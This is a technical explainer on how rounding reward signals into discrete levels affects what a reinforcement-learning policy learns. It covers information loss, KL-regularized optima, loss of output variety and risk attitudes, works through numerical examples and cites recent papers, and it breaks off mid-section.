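# How quantizing reward signals into discrete levels changes what a policy learns

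## Rewards, levels and thresholds

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its behaviour and making higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The score, called the reward, can be a real number such as 0.83, one of a few grades, or a single pass/fail bit. Designers often have a choice because they can round a fine score into coarser levels, which is called reward quantization. Engineers do this when they train language models, train robots on recordings of earlier attempts, turn ratings into comparisons, or build generators that take a quality grade as part of their input. Rounding makes some behaviours indistinguishable to the learner. Whether that does harm depends on whether their original scores differed because of real quality or measurement error.

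Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces the field with the example of a thermostat that earns 1 when the room is within 2°F of a 70°F target and 0 otherwise. It earns 1 at both 68.5°F and 70°F, and 0 at both 67°F and 40°F. Although the reward is the same throughout the band, the thermostat may still learn to aim for the middle, because a room at 70°F is less likely to drift out of the band.

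### Policy, reward and advantage

A policy is the system being trained, which assigns a probability to every possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt, and in the usual set-up that Lambert describes, the whole response counts as one action with one reward. For a robot, the situation is a set of camera images, joint positions and an instruction, and one attempt at a task (an episode) consists of many actions in a row. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, so it equals the reward when a language model answers once and stops.

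The reward may come from an exact check, such as a unit test on a program, or from a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to score responses. Either way, it is a proxy reward, a measured quantity that stands in for the quality someone wants.

Verma (2026) points out in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that a score of 0.7 means little unless we know what the policy usually scores on the same question. The advantage of an action or response is how much better it did than the average expected in the same situation. Robot systems often estimate that average with a value function, a network that predicts the return from the current situation onwards. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, trained robots this way to make espresso and fold laundry. The robot loses 1 point for each step, nothing for finishing successfully, and a large number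 of points if the episode fails, so the return at any point in a successful episode is minus the number of steps remaining. An action has a positive advantage if the robot then progresses faster than the value function predicted.

Most training also holds the policy close to a reference policy. For a language model this is usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. In offline learning, where the system learns from stored data, it is whatever policy produced the data; for Amin and colleagues that is a mixture of human operators and earlier versions of the robot's own policy. The KL penalty puts a price on moving away. The KL divergence between the new policy and the reference policy is the average, over responses that the new policy produces, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the reference probability. It is zero when the two policies agree. Training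 then maximises

expected reward − β × KL divergence,

and a larger β keeps the policy nearer to its starting point.

### What a quantizer does

A quantizer is a function q that replaces a score r by one of K values. Thresholds t₁ < t₂ < … cut the range of scores into K intervals, the levels, and level k carries the value vₖ:

q(r) = vₖ whenever tₖ₋₁ ≤ r < tₖ,

where the lowest level has no lower bound and the highest no upper bound. Every score inside a level comes out as the same number, so nobody can work back from q(r) to r. The definition contains three separate choices, and descriptions of training methods often mention only the first.

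Granularity is the number of levels, K. A pass/fail reward has K = 2. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) used K = 5 when training a language model to produce less toxic text.

The thresholds can be absolute or relative. An absolute threshold is fixed in advance. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, includes experiments on locating objects in images, which score each predicted box by its overlap with the true one and set the threshold at 0.5 in one run and 0.75 in another. A box that barely clears the threshold then gets the same reward as a nearly perfect one. A relative threshold depends on other samples. Lu and colleagues sort all the text they have collected by reward and divide it into five equal parts, so the thresholds are quantiles that move as the model improves.

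The third choice is the value of each level. A pass can be worth 1 or 10, with a failure worth 0. Under a KL penalty this scale matters, because multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect on the best policy as dividing β by ten. With three or more levels, the spacing matters too. Values of 0, 1 and 10 favor the top level far more than values of 0, 1 and 2 do, though the order is the same. If the only aim is to minimize squared error from the original scores, the best value for a level is the average of the scores inside it. In some methods the levels have no numerical values, because the policy receives them only as labels.

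### One prompt, eight responses

Suppose a language model answers one prompt eight times and a scorer rates the responses 0.12, 0.35, 0.48, 0.52, 0.55, 0.61, 0.83 and 0.97. The table shows these scores raw and under three quantizers: a median split, which labels the better half 1 and the rest 0; an absolute threshold of 0.8; and four equal-frequency levels with two responses each.

| Raw score | Median split (threshold 0.535) | Absolute threshold 0.8 | Four equal-frequency levels |
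| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.48 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.52 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.61 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.83 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.97 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The median split separates 0.52 from 0.55, a gap of 0.03, but merges 0.55 with 0.97, a gap of 0.42. The absolute threshold separates the two best responses from the rest but treats 0.61 and 0.12 as equal failures. Four levels partly fix this by separating 0.55 from 0.97, but they still separate 0.52 from 0.55 and merge 0.83 with 0.97. Equal-frequency levels are narrow where scores are close together and wide where they are sparse. In this example, the second level spans 0.04 and the lowest spans 0.23.

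Two rules that both sound like "better than typical" can label the same response differently. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) takes stored responses from language-model training and reduces the same scores to two levels in four ways, marking as positive either the responses above the group's average or the top 25, 50 or 75 percent. The average of the eight scores above is about 0.554, so the response at 0.55 is positive under the top-50-percent rule but not under the above-average rule.

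### Where a level enters training

The most direct way to use a level is to maximise it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples several responses to the same prompt and computes each one's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update makes above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely, with a limit on how far one step can go. In Verma's example, four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If all four score the same, every advantage is zero and the rewards from that prompt contribute nothing to the update. Among the eight responses above, the one scoring 0.55 has a slightly negative advantage when raw scores are used. After a median split, its advantage is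 +1, the same as that of the response scoring 0.97.

A level can also determine which data the policy imitates. *DeepSeekMath* describes a method that samples answers, keeps the correct ones and trains the model to reproduce them. With a threshold of 0.8, this kind of filtering would train the model equally on the responses at 0.83 and 0.97 and drop the other six. A softer version keeps every sample and gives better ones more weight. Amin and colleagues object that such weighting methods also discard or heavily discount much of the data in practice.

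Their own system gives the policy the level as an input, which is called conditioning. During training, each recorded action comes with the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", and in use the robot always receives "Advantage: positive". Lu and colleagues do the same for text, with a special symbol for each of their five levels, and give the model the highest one when it writes. With conditioning, poor samples remain useful because the policy learns from them what the low label means.

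Finally, levels can be used to label comparisons. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses, learning from which of the two is better, without a separate reward model. If the ordering comes from quantized scores, two responses in the same level are tied, so the pair provides no preference to learn from. The eight raw scores order all 28 pairs. Four equal-frequency levels order 24 of them, the median split orders 16, and the absolute threshold of 0.8 orders only 12. The median split and the 0.8 threshold both produce two levels, so the difference between them comes entirely from where the cut lies.

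### Coarse rewards and sparse rewards

Granularity is how many values a reward can take, and density is how often feedback arrives during an episode. People often confuse the two because the most familiar reward, a pass or fail at the end, is both coarse and sparse. The thermostat's reward is coarse but dense, because it has two values and arrives at every step. A reward can also be fine and sparse. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trains a language model to use tools while answering questions. In one experiment, it replaces a pass/fail check of the final answer with a score between 0 and 1 for how much its words overlap with the correct answer. The model still receives only one reward, at the end. Average accuracy over five benchmarks hardly changed, at 48.2 against 48.0 percent.

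"Sparse" is also used more loosely for rewards that are rarely above zero. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two rewards for a model that learns to draw points and lines on images. One gives 1 if the drawing lies within a distance of 10 of the correct place and 0 otherwise. The other gives max(0, 1 − d/T), where d is the distance and T a tolerance, so near misses get partial credit. The paper calls the first reward "too sparse". The model used the point-marking tool 0.23 times per sample under it and 0.643 times after the switch to the second. Both rewards score the same drawing but differ in granularity. The strict threshold put almost every early attempt in the bottom level, where they all tied. A looser threshold would also have broken some of those ties, and the comparison does not show how much of the improvement it alone would have produced.

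Reward density can change while the number of levels stays fixed. Amin and colleagues give a reward at every step, but it is −1 whatever the robot does, so it provides no new information until the outcome. O'Mahoney and Havoutis (2026), in *DistAL*, object that such a reward separates states mainly by how far along the task they appear, so a secure grasp and one that barely holds the object get the same value. They replace the constant step penalty with one that grows as the camera image moves away from the images in the robot's original training data, and they keep the large penalty for failure. The policy still receives only a positive or negative label, with the threshold set so that 30 percent of the labels are positive. The better feedback over time raised mean success on a simulated benchmark and seven altered versions of it slightly, from 77.2 to 78.4 percent.

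### Bins inside a value function

Many recent systems also use discrete values in the value function, where they need not make the reward coarse. These systems train the value function to choose among bins instead of predicting a number directly. Amin and colleagues divide the possible returns into 201 bins, train the network to assign a probability to each, and average the bins' values, weighted by those probabilities. A network that assigns 60 percent probability to −0.40 and 40 percent to −0.30 predicts −0.36, which need not be the value of any bin.

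Researchers take this detour because large networks often train better on classification than on regression. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) reports 1.8 to 2.1 times the performance on sets of Atari games after such a switch, and attributes the benefit largely to better tolerance of noisy and shifting targets. Assigning a target to the nearest bin can still lose precision, and the errors can build up when the network learns from its own earlier predictions. Splitting the target between the two neighbouring bins avoids this. With bins at 0.3 and 0.4, a target of 0.37 becomes 30 percent on the lower bin and 70 percent on the upper, which gives a weighted average of 0.37.

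The robot system of Amin and colleagues computes a real-valued advantage from the averaged prediction, then compares it with a threshold to assign one of two labels. This comparison is the rounding that affects the policy. More bins could make the advantage estimate more accurate and so put more actions on the correct side of the threshold, but the policy would still receive one bit per action.

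## How much information rounding a reward removes

A two-level label carries at most one bit, and usually less. Information theory measures a message by how hard it was to predict, so a failure says little about a task that the policy nearly always fails. If the policy passes with probability p, the entropy of the reward, which is its average information content, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

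A pass/fail reward carries an average of 1 bit per attempt at a pass rate of 50 percent, 0.47 bits at 10 percent and 0.08 bits at 1 percent. The average is low at 1 percent because a pass, which carries 6.6 bits, occurs only about once in a hundred attempts, and each failure carries about 0.014 bits. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) applies the same entropy formula to groups of eight attempts. A group with four passes supplies 1 bit per attempt, a group with two passes 0.81, and a group with one pass 0.54.

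With K levels that occur with probabilities p₁ to p_K, the entropy is the average of log₂(1/pₖ), weighted by pₖ. The average of 1/pₖ under the same weights is K, and an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so the entropy is at most log₂ K. It reaches this maximum only when all levels are equally likely, as equal-frequency levels are by construction. For the eight responses in the earlier example, four equal-frequency levels provide 2 bits per response, and the median split provides 1. The absolute threshold of 0.8, which two responses passed, provides 0.81. As the policy improves, a median split still provides 1 bit, while the entropy under an absolute threshold changes with the pass rate.

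### Bits about quality

Entropy counts noise as well as signal. A scorer that picked one of eight grades at random would supply 3 bits per response, none of them about quality. The relevant quantity is the mutual information between the level L and the true quality Q,

I(L; Q) = H(L) − H(L | Q),

which is the entropy of the level minus whatever entropy remains for someone who already knows the quality.

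Suppose half of all answers are right, and a scorer gives wrong answers a uniformly random grade from 1 to 4 and right answers a uniformly random grade from 5 to 8. The grade has 3 bits of entropy. Once we know whether the answer is right, four equally likely grades remain, which is 2 bits, so the grade carries 1 bit of information about whether the answer is right. A two-level reward with its threshold between 4 and 5 keeps that whole bit. If the threshold is between 7 and 8, three quarters of the right answers get the same reward as the wrong ones, and the reward keeps only 0.14 bits.

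Rounding cannot increase the mutual information between score and correctness, because the rounded score is computed from the original score alone. It can still help a learner that uses scores as numbers. Without rounding, the gap between 5 and 8 affects training as if it were a real difference, though in this example it is pure noise. Rounding at the right threshold raises the correlation between score and correctness from 0.87 to 1.

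### The cost of a single cut

That example has a sharp boundary. When quality varies smoothly, splitting it into two levels removes more information. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, shows that if two normally distributed variables have correlation r, splitting one of them at its mean reduces the correlation to 0.798r. The factor is √(2/π), the correlation between a normal variable and its own sign. The explained variance is multiplied by the square of this factor, 2/π, so about 64 percent of it remains.

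In training, one variable could be the reward and the other a feature of the responses, such as how often the model checks its own work. If the two correlate at 0.30, a researcher needs 84 responses for an 80 percent chance of detecting the link at the usual 5 percent significance level. After a median split, the researcher needs 133. Thresholds farther from the median require even more. The last column below comes from Cohen, and the entropies follow from the formula above.

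| Threshold | Share of samples passing | Entropy (bits) | Share of explained variance kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the mean | 50% | 1.00 | 64% |
| 0.5 standard deviations above | 31% | 0.89 | 58% |
| 1 standard deviation above | 16% | 0.63 | 44% |
| 1.5 standard deviations above | 7% | 0.35 | 27% |

Noise in a score is no reason to round it if quality and error are both normal, though people sometimes defend a cut that way. Cohen argues that measurement error has already lowered the correlation, and the cut multiplies what is left by the same 0.798. Cohen allows that rounding can raise a correlation when the underlying relation is a step, as with the right and wrong answers above, but calls such cases uncommon in behavioural science. They are probably more common among rewards, since a program either passes its tests or does not.

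The 64 percent also depends on the shape of the distribution. Gelman and Park (2008), in *Splitting a Predictor at the Upper Quarter or Third*, simulated several shapes and compared the precision of a slope estimated from split data with that of ordinary regression. A two-way split was 75 percent as efficient as regression for evenly spread scores, 63 percent for normal ones and 49 percent for the Laplace distribution, which has long tails. Splitting loses more information when the tails are long because it merges the extreme scores, which are the most informative, with ordinary ones. Skew also changes the best threshold. For data with a long upper tail, *The effect of dichotomization of skewed adjustment covariates* recommends splitting at about the 67th percentile instead of the median.

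### Diminishing returns from more levels

Max (1960), in *Quantizing for Minimum Distortion*, worked out how much of the lost information a third or fourth level recovers when signals are normally distributed, using the thresholds and level values that minimize the average squared error. Lloyd (1982), in *Least Squares Quantization in PCM*, reached the same solution. Both add a second rule to the one that a level's value should be the average of its scores: each threshold must lie midway between the values on either side. Lloyd's procedure starts from arbitrary thresholds and applies the two rules in turn. No step can increase the error, but the procedure may settle on a solution that is not the best overall.

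The table shows the share of the original variance that the rounded scores keep, calculated from Max's errors. It also shows this share for equal-frequency levels, calculated for the same normal curve.

| Levels | Variance kept, best levels | Entropy, best levels (bits) | Variance kept, equal-frequency levels | Entropy, equal-frequency levels (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 63.7% | 1.00 | 63.7% | 1.00 |
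| 3 | 81.0% | 1.54 | 79.3% | 1.58 |
| 4 | 88.3% | 1.91 | 86.1% | 2.00 |
| 8 | 96.5% | 2.83 | 94.5% | 3.00 |

Adding a third level recovers almost half of the information lost by splitting rewards at the median. Going from four levels to eight adds about 8 points, and using more than eight adds at most 3.5 more. If a scorer's own errors are larger than that, as is likely for most human ratings, a finer scale adds little.

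Equal-frequency levels supply more bits than the best quantizer with the same number of levels, but reproduce the scores slightly less accurately. With four levels, the best quantizer puts only about 16 percent of the samples in each outer level, to represent extreme scores more accurately. The difference is small, and a poor choice of level values can lose much more of the variance. Three equal-frequency levels with values 0, 1 and 2 keep 79 percent of the variance, measured by squared correlation. With values 0, 1 and 10, the same levels keep 65 percent, hardly more than a median split.

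Gelman and Park also get 81 percent for normally distributed data by comparing the top 27 percent with the bottom 27 percent and ignoring the middle. Gary McClelland disputes their calculation for three groups in a reply that appears in *Gary McClelland agrees with me* (2015). He objects mainly to rounding several variables in the same regression, because rounded variables do not correlate with one another as the originals did. A reward that adds a rounded score for correctness to a rounded score for style would have this problem too.

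### Dithering

These figures are for one reading of each score. Repeated readings can recover detail finer than the levels if the score contains random noise before it is rounded. Adding such noise on purpose is called dithering.

Without noise, a score of 0.37 rounded at a threshold of 0.5 gives 0 every time, however often anyone repeats the measurement. Adding a uniform random number between −0.5 and 0.5 before each rounding makes the result 1 whenever the random number is at least 0.13. This happens 37 percent of the time, so the average of the results approaches 0.37. The typical error of that average is about 0.05 after 100 readings and about 0.005 after 10,000.

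The noise has to be large enough to push the score across the rounding threshold, and it has to be drawn again for each measurement. With noise between −0.1 and 0.1, a score of 0.37 never exceeds 0.47, so it always rounds to 0. Rerunning the same unit test on the same stored program also adds no information, because the result cannot change.

Pass/fail training often already has the randomness that dithering would add. A robot's grip succeeds on some attempts and slips on others, and a language model samples a different solution each time. If one approach succeeds 80 percent of the time and another 60 percent, a single reward can't distinguish them, but their average rewards can. The thermostat with the 2°F band can learn to aim for 70°F in the same way, because draughts randomly change the temperature.

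Recovering detail like this takes extra samples. Suppose two behaviours have average quality 0.40 and 0.45, each attempt varies around its average with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the threshold is 0.5. The behaviours pass about 16 and 31 percent of the time. To separate them by two standard errors, a learner needs about 62 attempts at each with pass/fail rewards and 32 with the unrounded scores. Averaging pass/fail rewards also recovers only how often each behaviour passes. If two behaviours pass equally often but one passes with far better results, more trials will not reveal the difference.

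### Bits per episode

*LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) made the amount of information in a reward a practical question for language models. LoRA reduces the compute needed for training by freezing a model's weights and learning a small correction, called an adapter, whose size depends on a number called its rank. The Lab found that adapters of rank 1, the smallest possible, matched full training in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, and offered an explanation based on how many bits of information the reward provides.

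In a basic policy-gradient method, each update G is a direction multiplied by an advantage. The direction is the one that makes the sampled response more likely, and the learner can compute it from the policy and the response alone. Only the advantage depends on the reward function R, which the learner does not know. It follows that

I(G; R | history) ≤ H(advantage) ≤ log₂ B,

where B is the number of values the advantage can take. With pass/fail rewards this comes to roughly 1 bit per episode, whatever the size of the model. Supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce given text, supplies about 1 bit per token. The Lab's mathematics run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so it could supply at most 320,000 bits, and at a pass rate of 10 percent the ceiling would be about 150,000. The rank-1 adapter had 3 million parameters, and earlier work suggests that a network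 can store about 2 bits in each. The Lab limits the claim to policy gradients, since an algorithm that also learned to predict what happens during an episode could extract more.

Reinforcement learning yields very little information per token when episodes are long. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) puts the yield below 0.0001 bits per token for reasoning chains of more than 10,000 tokens, against perhaps 3 bits per token late in pre-training. Producing those tokens also takes more computation than reading existing text, according to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). A finer reward could carry more information, up to 32 bits for a 32-bit number, but the Oxford essay argues that a model probably could not use more than a few of them. The Lloyd-Max figures support this, since eight levels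 capture nearly all the variance of a normal score. Rounding a reward to pass/fail may therefore remove a couple of useful bits per episode, and restoring them would still leave reinforcement learning with far less information per token than supervised text.

A policy can still learn from these few bits. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) argue that k sampled answers supply only k × H(reward) bits about the task per prompt, and that the rest of the information in the samples is noise, which cancels over repeated sampling. They trained 13 parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, making three passes through 7,500 problems with 4 attempts at each problem per pass. These 90,000 episodes supplied at most 90,000 bits of reward, while the 13 parameters occupy 208 bits. The model reached 91 percent accuracy, compared with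 83 percent when the same number of parameters learned from worked solutions. It is less clear how much training improved accuracy, because the paper reports the untrained model's accuracy as 76 percent in its text and 88.2 percent in a results table.

If small adapters suffice because rewards carry few bits, richer feedback should need larger adapters. *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* (Gernitis, 2026), a student project at Stanford, compared one reward per answer, one per reasoning step and one per token. In all three cases, a rank-1 adapter performed about as well as full training. With one reward per answer, for example, accuracy was 55.0 percent for rank 1 and 55.3 percent for full training. The experiments are too small to support Gernitis's conclusion that the dynamics of optimization matter and information content does not. Each run used 1,600 responses and was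 scored on 100 test problems, and even the per-token reward may not have supplied enough information to fill the smallest adapter. Still, the result makes the success of rank 1 poor evidence that small adapters suffice because rewards carry few bits.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, directly measured how much information adapters store about their training examples. They trained identical adapters on three-digit addition, some to imitate the correct answers and others by GRPO with a pass/fail reward. Both kinds reached about 94 percent accuracy. They then measured how much better each adapter predicted the answers it had trained on than comparable unseen ones, and subtracted the same gap for adapters trained on other sums. The imitation adapters had stored about 193 bits specific to the training examples, and the GRPO adapters about 57. The GRPO adapters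 could store whole answers because the model already produced most of them, and rewarding a sampled answer reinforces all of its text.

The outcome was different when Tan and colleagues planted random two-digit codes, which the model rarely guessed, in the training data. Each code was worth 6.6 bits. After four plantings and three passes through the data, imitation had stored 5.4 of those bits on average, while GRPO stored no bits of any code, even one planted 64 times. In 1,536 attempts at such a code, the model guessed it between 0 and 10 times. An ideal learner would know the code for certain after one rewarded guess, but the code that GRPO guessed ten times became only 0.48 bits easier to predict. The learning rule therefore wasted most of the information that the reward supplied here.

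## Which policy is optimal under a rounded reward

Rounding the reward changes which policy is optimal, so even a learner that wasted no information would end up with a different policy. When training includes a KL penalty, one formula gives the optimal policy for any reward, so we can work out exactly what rounding changes.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, let π₀(y) be the reference policy's probability of response y, and r(y) the reward of that response. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

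Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where both sums run over all responses and the probabilities π(y) must add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier λ, an extra variable that enforces the constraint. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero:

r(y) − β (log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.

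Since β and λ are the same for every response, log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must equal r(y)/β plus a constant. The optimum is therefore

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, rewrites the objective as β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). This form makes it clear that π* is the only maximum, because any other policy falls short by β times its divergence from π*.

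With a rounded reward, every response in level k has the same value vₖ, so its probability is multiplied by the same factor, exp(vₖ/β)/Z. If the reference policy puts a total probability Pₖ on level k, the optimum puts

Pₖ exp(vₖ/β) / Σⱼ Pⱼ exp(vⱼ/β)

on it. Inside the level nothing moves. If the reference policy wrote one passing answer three times as often as another, so does the optimum, even if the rarer answer had a much higher score before rounding.

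For a pass/fail reward with values 1 and 0, a pass rate of p under the reference policy becomes

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (1 − p + p e^(1/β)),

which means that the odds of passing grow by a factor of e^(1/β). With p = 0.2 and β = 0.5, the factor is 7.39, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 1.85 and the pass rate from 0.2 to about 0.65. The same β would take a pass rate of 0.02 only to 0.13. Dymetman therefore suggests choosing the pass rate one wants and working out β from it. To reach 90 percent, β has to be about 0.23 if the reference policy passes 10 percent of the time, and 0.45 if it passes half the time.

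*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) works out the formula's two boundary cases. If the reference policy never passes on a prompt, or always does, the optimum is the reference policy. In the first case, any policy that puts probability on a passing response has infinite KL divergence from the reference, and in the second there is no reward left to gain. A finer reward could still provide a learning signal on both kinds of prompt.

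### What remains as the penalty shrinks

The eight responses from the earlier example show how the optimal policies under raw and rounded rewards diverge as β falls. Suppose the reference policy produces each response with probability 12.5 percent. The table gives the optimal probabilities of the responses that scored 0.97 and 0.55, both of which the median split labels 1.

| β | Raw reward: 0.97 | Raw reward: 0.55 | Median split: 0.97 | Median split: 0.55 |
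| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 25% | 11% | 22% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 76% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.02 | 99.9% | 0% | 25% | 25% |

As β approaches zero, the optimal policy under the raw reward puts all its probability on the single best response. Under the median split, it keeps all four responses in the better half, in their original proportions. Dymetman proves that, in general, the limit with a binary reward is the reference policy conditioned on success, with all failures removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to one. With a continuous reward, the limit is the reference policy conditioned on reaching the maximum reward, which usually only one response does.

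Rounding therefore preserves variety. After the median split, the limiting policy still produces four answers, which is useful if a user wants alternatives or a problem needs several attempts. Under the raw reward, a response scoring 0.96 would eventually disappear because another scored 0.97, even though that gap may be no more than scorer error. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* argues that maximising expected return causes such a collapse among outcomes of comparable quality, and that weak regularization or too little exploration do not fully explain it.

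But the policy learns nothing about quality above the threshold. In the example, the average raw score starts at 0.55. As β shrinks, the score approaches 0.97 with the raw reward, but with the median split it can't rise above 0.74, the average of the better half. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* also objects that a policy trained on a single threshold may do well at that threshold but remain poor at higher ones.

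### The KL cost of taking the top fraction

Let q be the fraction of the reference policy's responses that pass. Conditioning on passing makes each passing response 1/q times as likely. The KL divergence from the reference policy is the average logarithm of this ratio over the new policy's responses, which is log(1/q) because the ratio is the same for all of them.

Keeping only the top half of the reference policy's responses gives a KL divergence from that policy of log 2, or 0.69 nats (1 bit). Keeping the top tenth gives 2.30 nats (3.3 bits), and the top hundredth gives 4.61 nats (6.6 bits). The divergence equals the information content of a pass, so it depends only on the fraction kept and not on how much better the top responses are.

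Dymetman shows that, of all policies that always pass, the conditioned policy diverges least from the reference policy. Any other such policy's divergence from the reference is log(1/q) plus its divergence from the conditioned policy. Among the eight responses, keeping the top four gives a divergence of log 2, while keeping only the best one gives log 8, three times as much. Stopping short of the limit reduces the divergence further. In the example with p = 0.2 and β = 0.5, the optimum has a divergence of 0.47, compared with 1.61 for the conditioned policy.

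Quantilizers, which sample from the top fraction of a reference policy, also target the conditioned policy, as do systems that take a reward level as input.

### Why trained policies still lose variety

In practice, language models trained on pass/fail rewards often produce much less varied outputs. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A proof earned 1 if the checker accepted it and 0 otherwise. The model trained with GRPO solved more of the 200 test problems than the original model when each had a single attempt, but the original model solved more when each had 16 attempts. On one problem, the GRPO model wrote the same proof 16 times.

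The lack of a KL penalty can explain this result, because Kruszewski and colleagues set β to zero in their main GRPO run, as many recent projects do. Without the penalty, every policy that always passes has an expected reward of 1, regardless of how many different proofs it produces. If chance favors one proof during training, the objective does nothing to restore variety. In a second run with β = 0.1, the model improved on fewer problems but kept nearly all of its ability to solve hard ones given enough attempts.

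Even with a penalty, the network may be unable to represent the conditioned policy. Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, which pass if the first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 sequences pass, and the reference policy produces one of them about 35 percent of the time. The trained policy's choice of third symbol can depend only on the second, so it can't directly match the third to the first. It can still pass reliably by producing less varied sequences. At β = 0.2, it puts 97 percent of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, whereas the conditioned policy would put about 49 percent on the other six passing sequences. At β = 0.1, the trained policy puts 97 percent on 000 alone.

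A small β makes this worse. The objective weighs the difference in pass rate between two policies against β times the difference in their KL divergences, so for a small enough β any gain in pass rate outweighs any loss of variety. Large language models are far less restricted than the toy policy, but they too can memorise one good answer more easily than they can reproduce the exact proportions of all the good answers. Dymetman presents this as a qualitative argument, not a guarantee.

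The result also depends on where training starts. Dymetman gave the toy policy access to both earlier symbols so that it could represent the conditioned policy exactly, but it still collapsed under gradient ascent with a small β. Starting from a solution for a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that mode collapse comes from the optimal policy itself, which tends to be concentrated when the penalty is weak and all correct answers earn the same reward. This is compatible with the formula above, because the optimum keeps the reference policy's proportions among them. A correct answer that was a thousand times rarer than another remains a thousand times rarer. Rounding therefore preserves the variety the reference policy already has but doesn't add any.

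Kruszewski and colleagues try to reach the conditioned policy by changing how they measure the trained policy's distance from it. The usual KL divergence, with the trained policy first, is infinite if the trained policy ever fails, because the conditioned policy gives failures zero probability. Reversing the order gives a finite number that becomes large when the trained policy gives a passing response very little probability. They train with a family of measures between these two. Policies trained with measures close to the reversed order solved the most problems in 256 attempts, while those trained with measures at the other end did better on a single attempt.

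### Rounding changes attitudes to risk

Rounding can also reverse which action is better when an action's outcome is partly random. Suppose action A always scores 0.6, while action B scores 1.0 or 0.3 with equal chance. B is better on average, at 0.65. With a pass threshold of 0.5, A always passes and B passes half the time, so A is better under the rounded reward. With a threshold of 0.8, A never passes and B still passes half the time, so B is better again.

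A pass/fail reward makes the policy maximise the probability of reaching the threshold. The policy avoids gambles when a safe action already reaches the threshold, but if only a gamble can reach it, the policy takes the gamble no matter how bad the result of failure is. The threshold can therefore make a policy cautious or reckless even though the designer intended neither.

The change can also be large. If the reference policy chooses A and B equally often and β is 0.1, the optimal policy under raw scores chooses B 62 percent of the time. With the threshold of 0.5, the optimal policy chooses A 99 percent of the time, because rounding turns B's lead of 0.05 into a lead of 0.5 for A.

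Random rounding avoids this. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) converts a score between 0 and 1 into a pass/fail label by assigning a pass with probability equal to the score. A passes 60 percent of the time and B 65 percent, so their averages are unchanged. As with dithering, the learner needs extra samples to average out the added noise.

### A reward as a sum of thresholds

Averaging over every possible threshold gives the original reward back. For a score r between 0 and 1,

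r = ∫₀¹ 1[r > τ] dτ,

where 1[r > τ] is a pass/fail reward with threshold τ. A score of 0.6 passes every threshold below 0.6 and fails the rest, so the integral is 0.6. Taking the average over a policy's responses gives the version in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*: the expected reward is the area under the curve that plots the probability of passing against the threshold.

Below a threshold of 0.3, both actions always pass. Between 0.3 and 0.6, A passes 50 percentage points more often, an advantage of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Between 0.6 and 1.0, B passes 50 points more often, an advantage of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. B's expected reward is therefore 0.05 higher. A single threshold compares the actions at only one point on this curve.

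When a rounded reward takes several equally spaced values from 0 to 1, its expected value is the average of the probabilities of clearing each threshold. With thresholds at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, A and B tie at 0.67. With ten thresholds at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, their averages are exactly 0.60 and 0.65. More levels bring the policy's attitude to risk closer to that of the original reward, though three levels do not always bring it closer than two.

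*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* also averages the logarithm of the pass probability across thresholds, instead of the probability itself, which gives more weight to high thresholds that the policy rarely reaches. Always choosing A would score minus infinity because A's reward never exceeds 0.6, whereas always choosing B would score 0.7 × log 0.5, or about −0.49.

### Changes that preserve the ranking of policies

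Designers alter rewards for many reasons, and some alterations are harmless even in problems with many steps. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogue them. One is positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Another is potential-based shaping, which adds

γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

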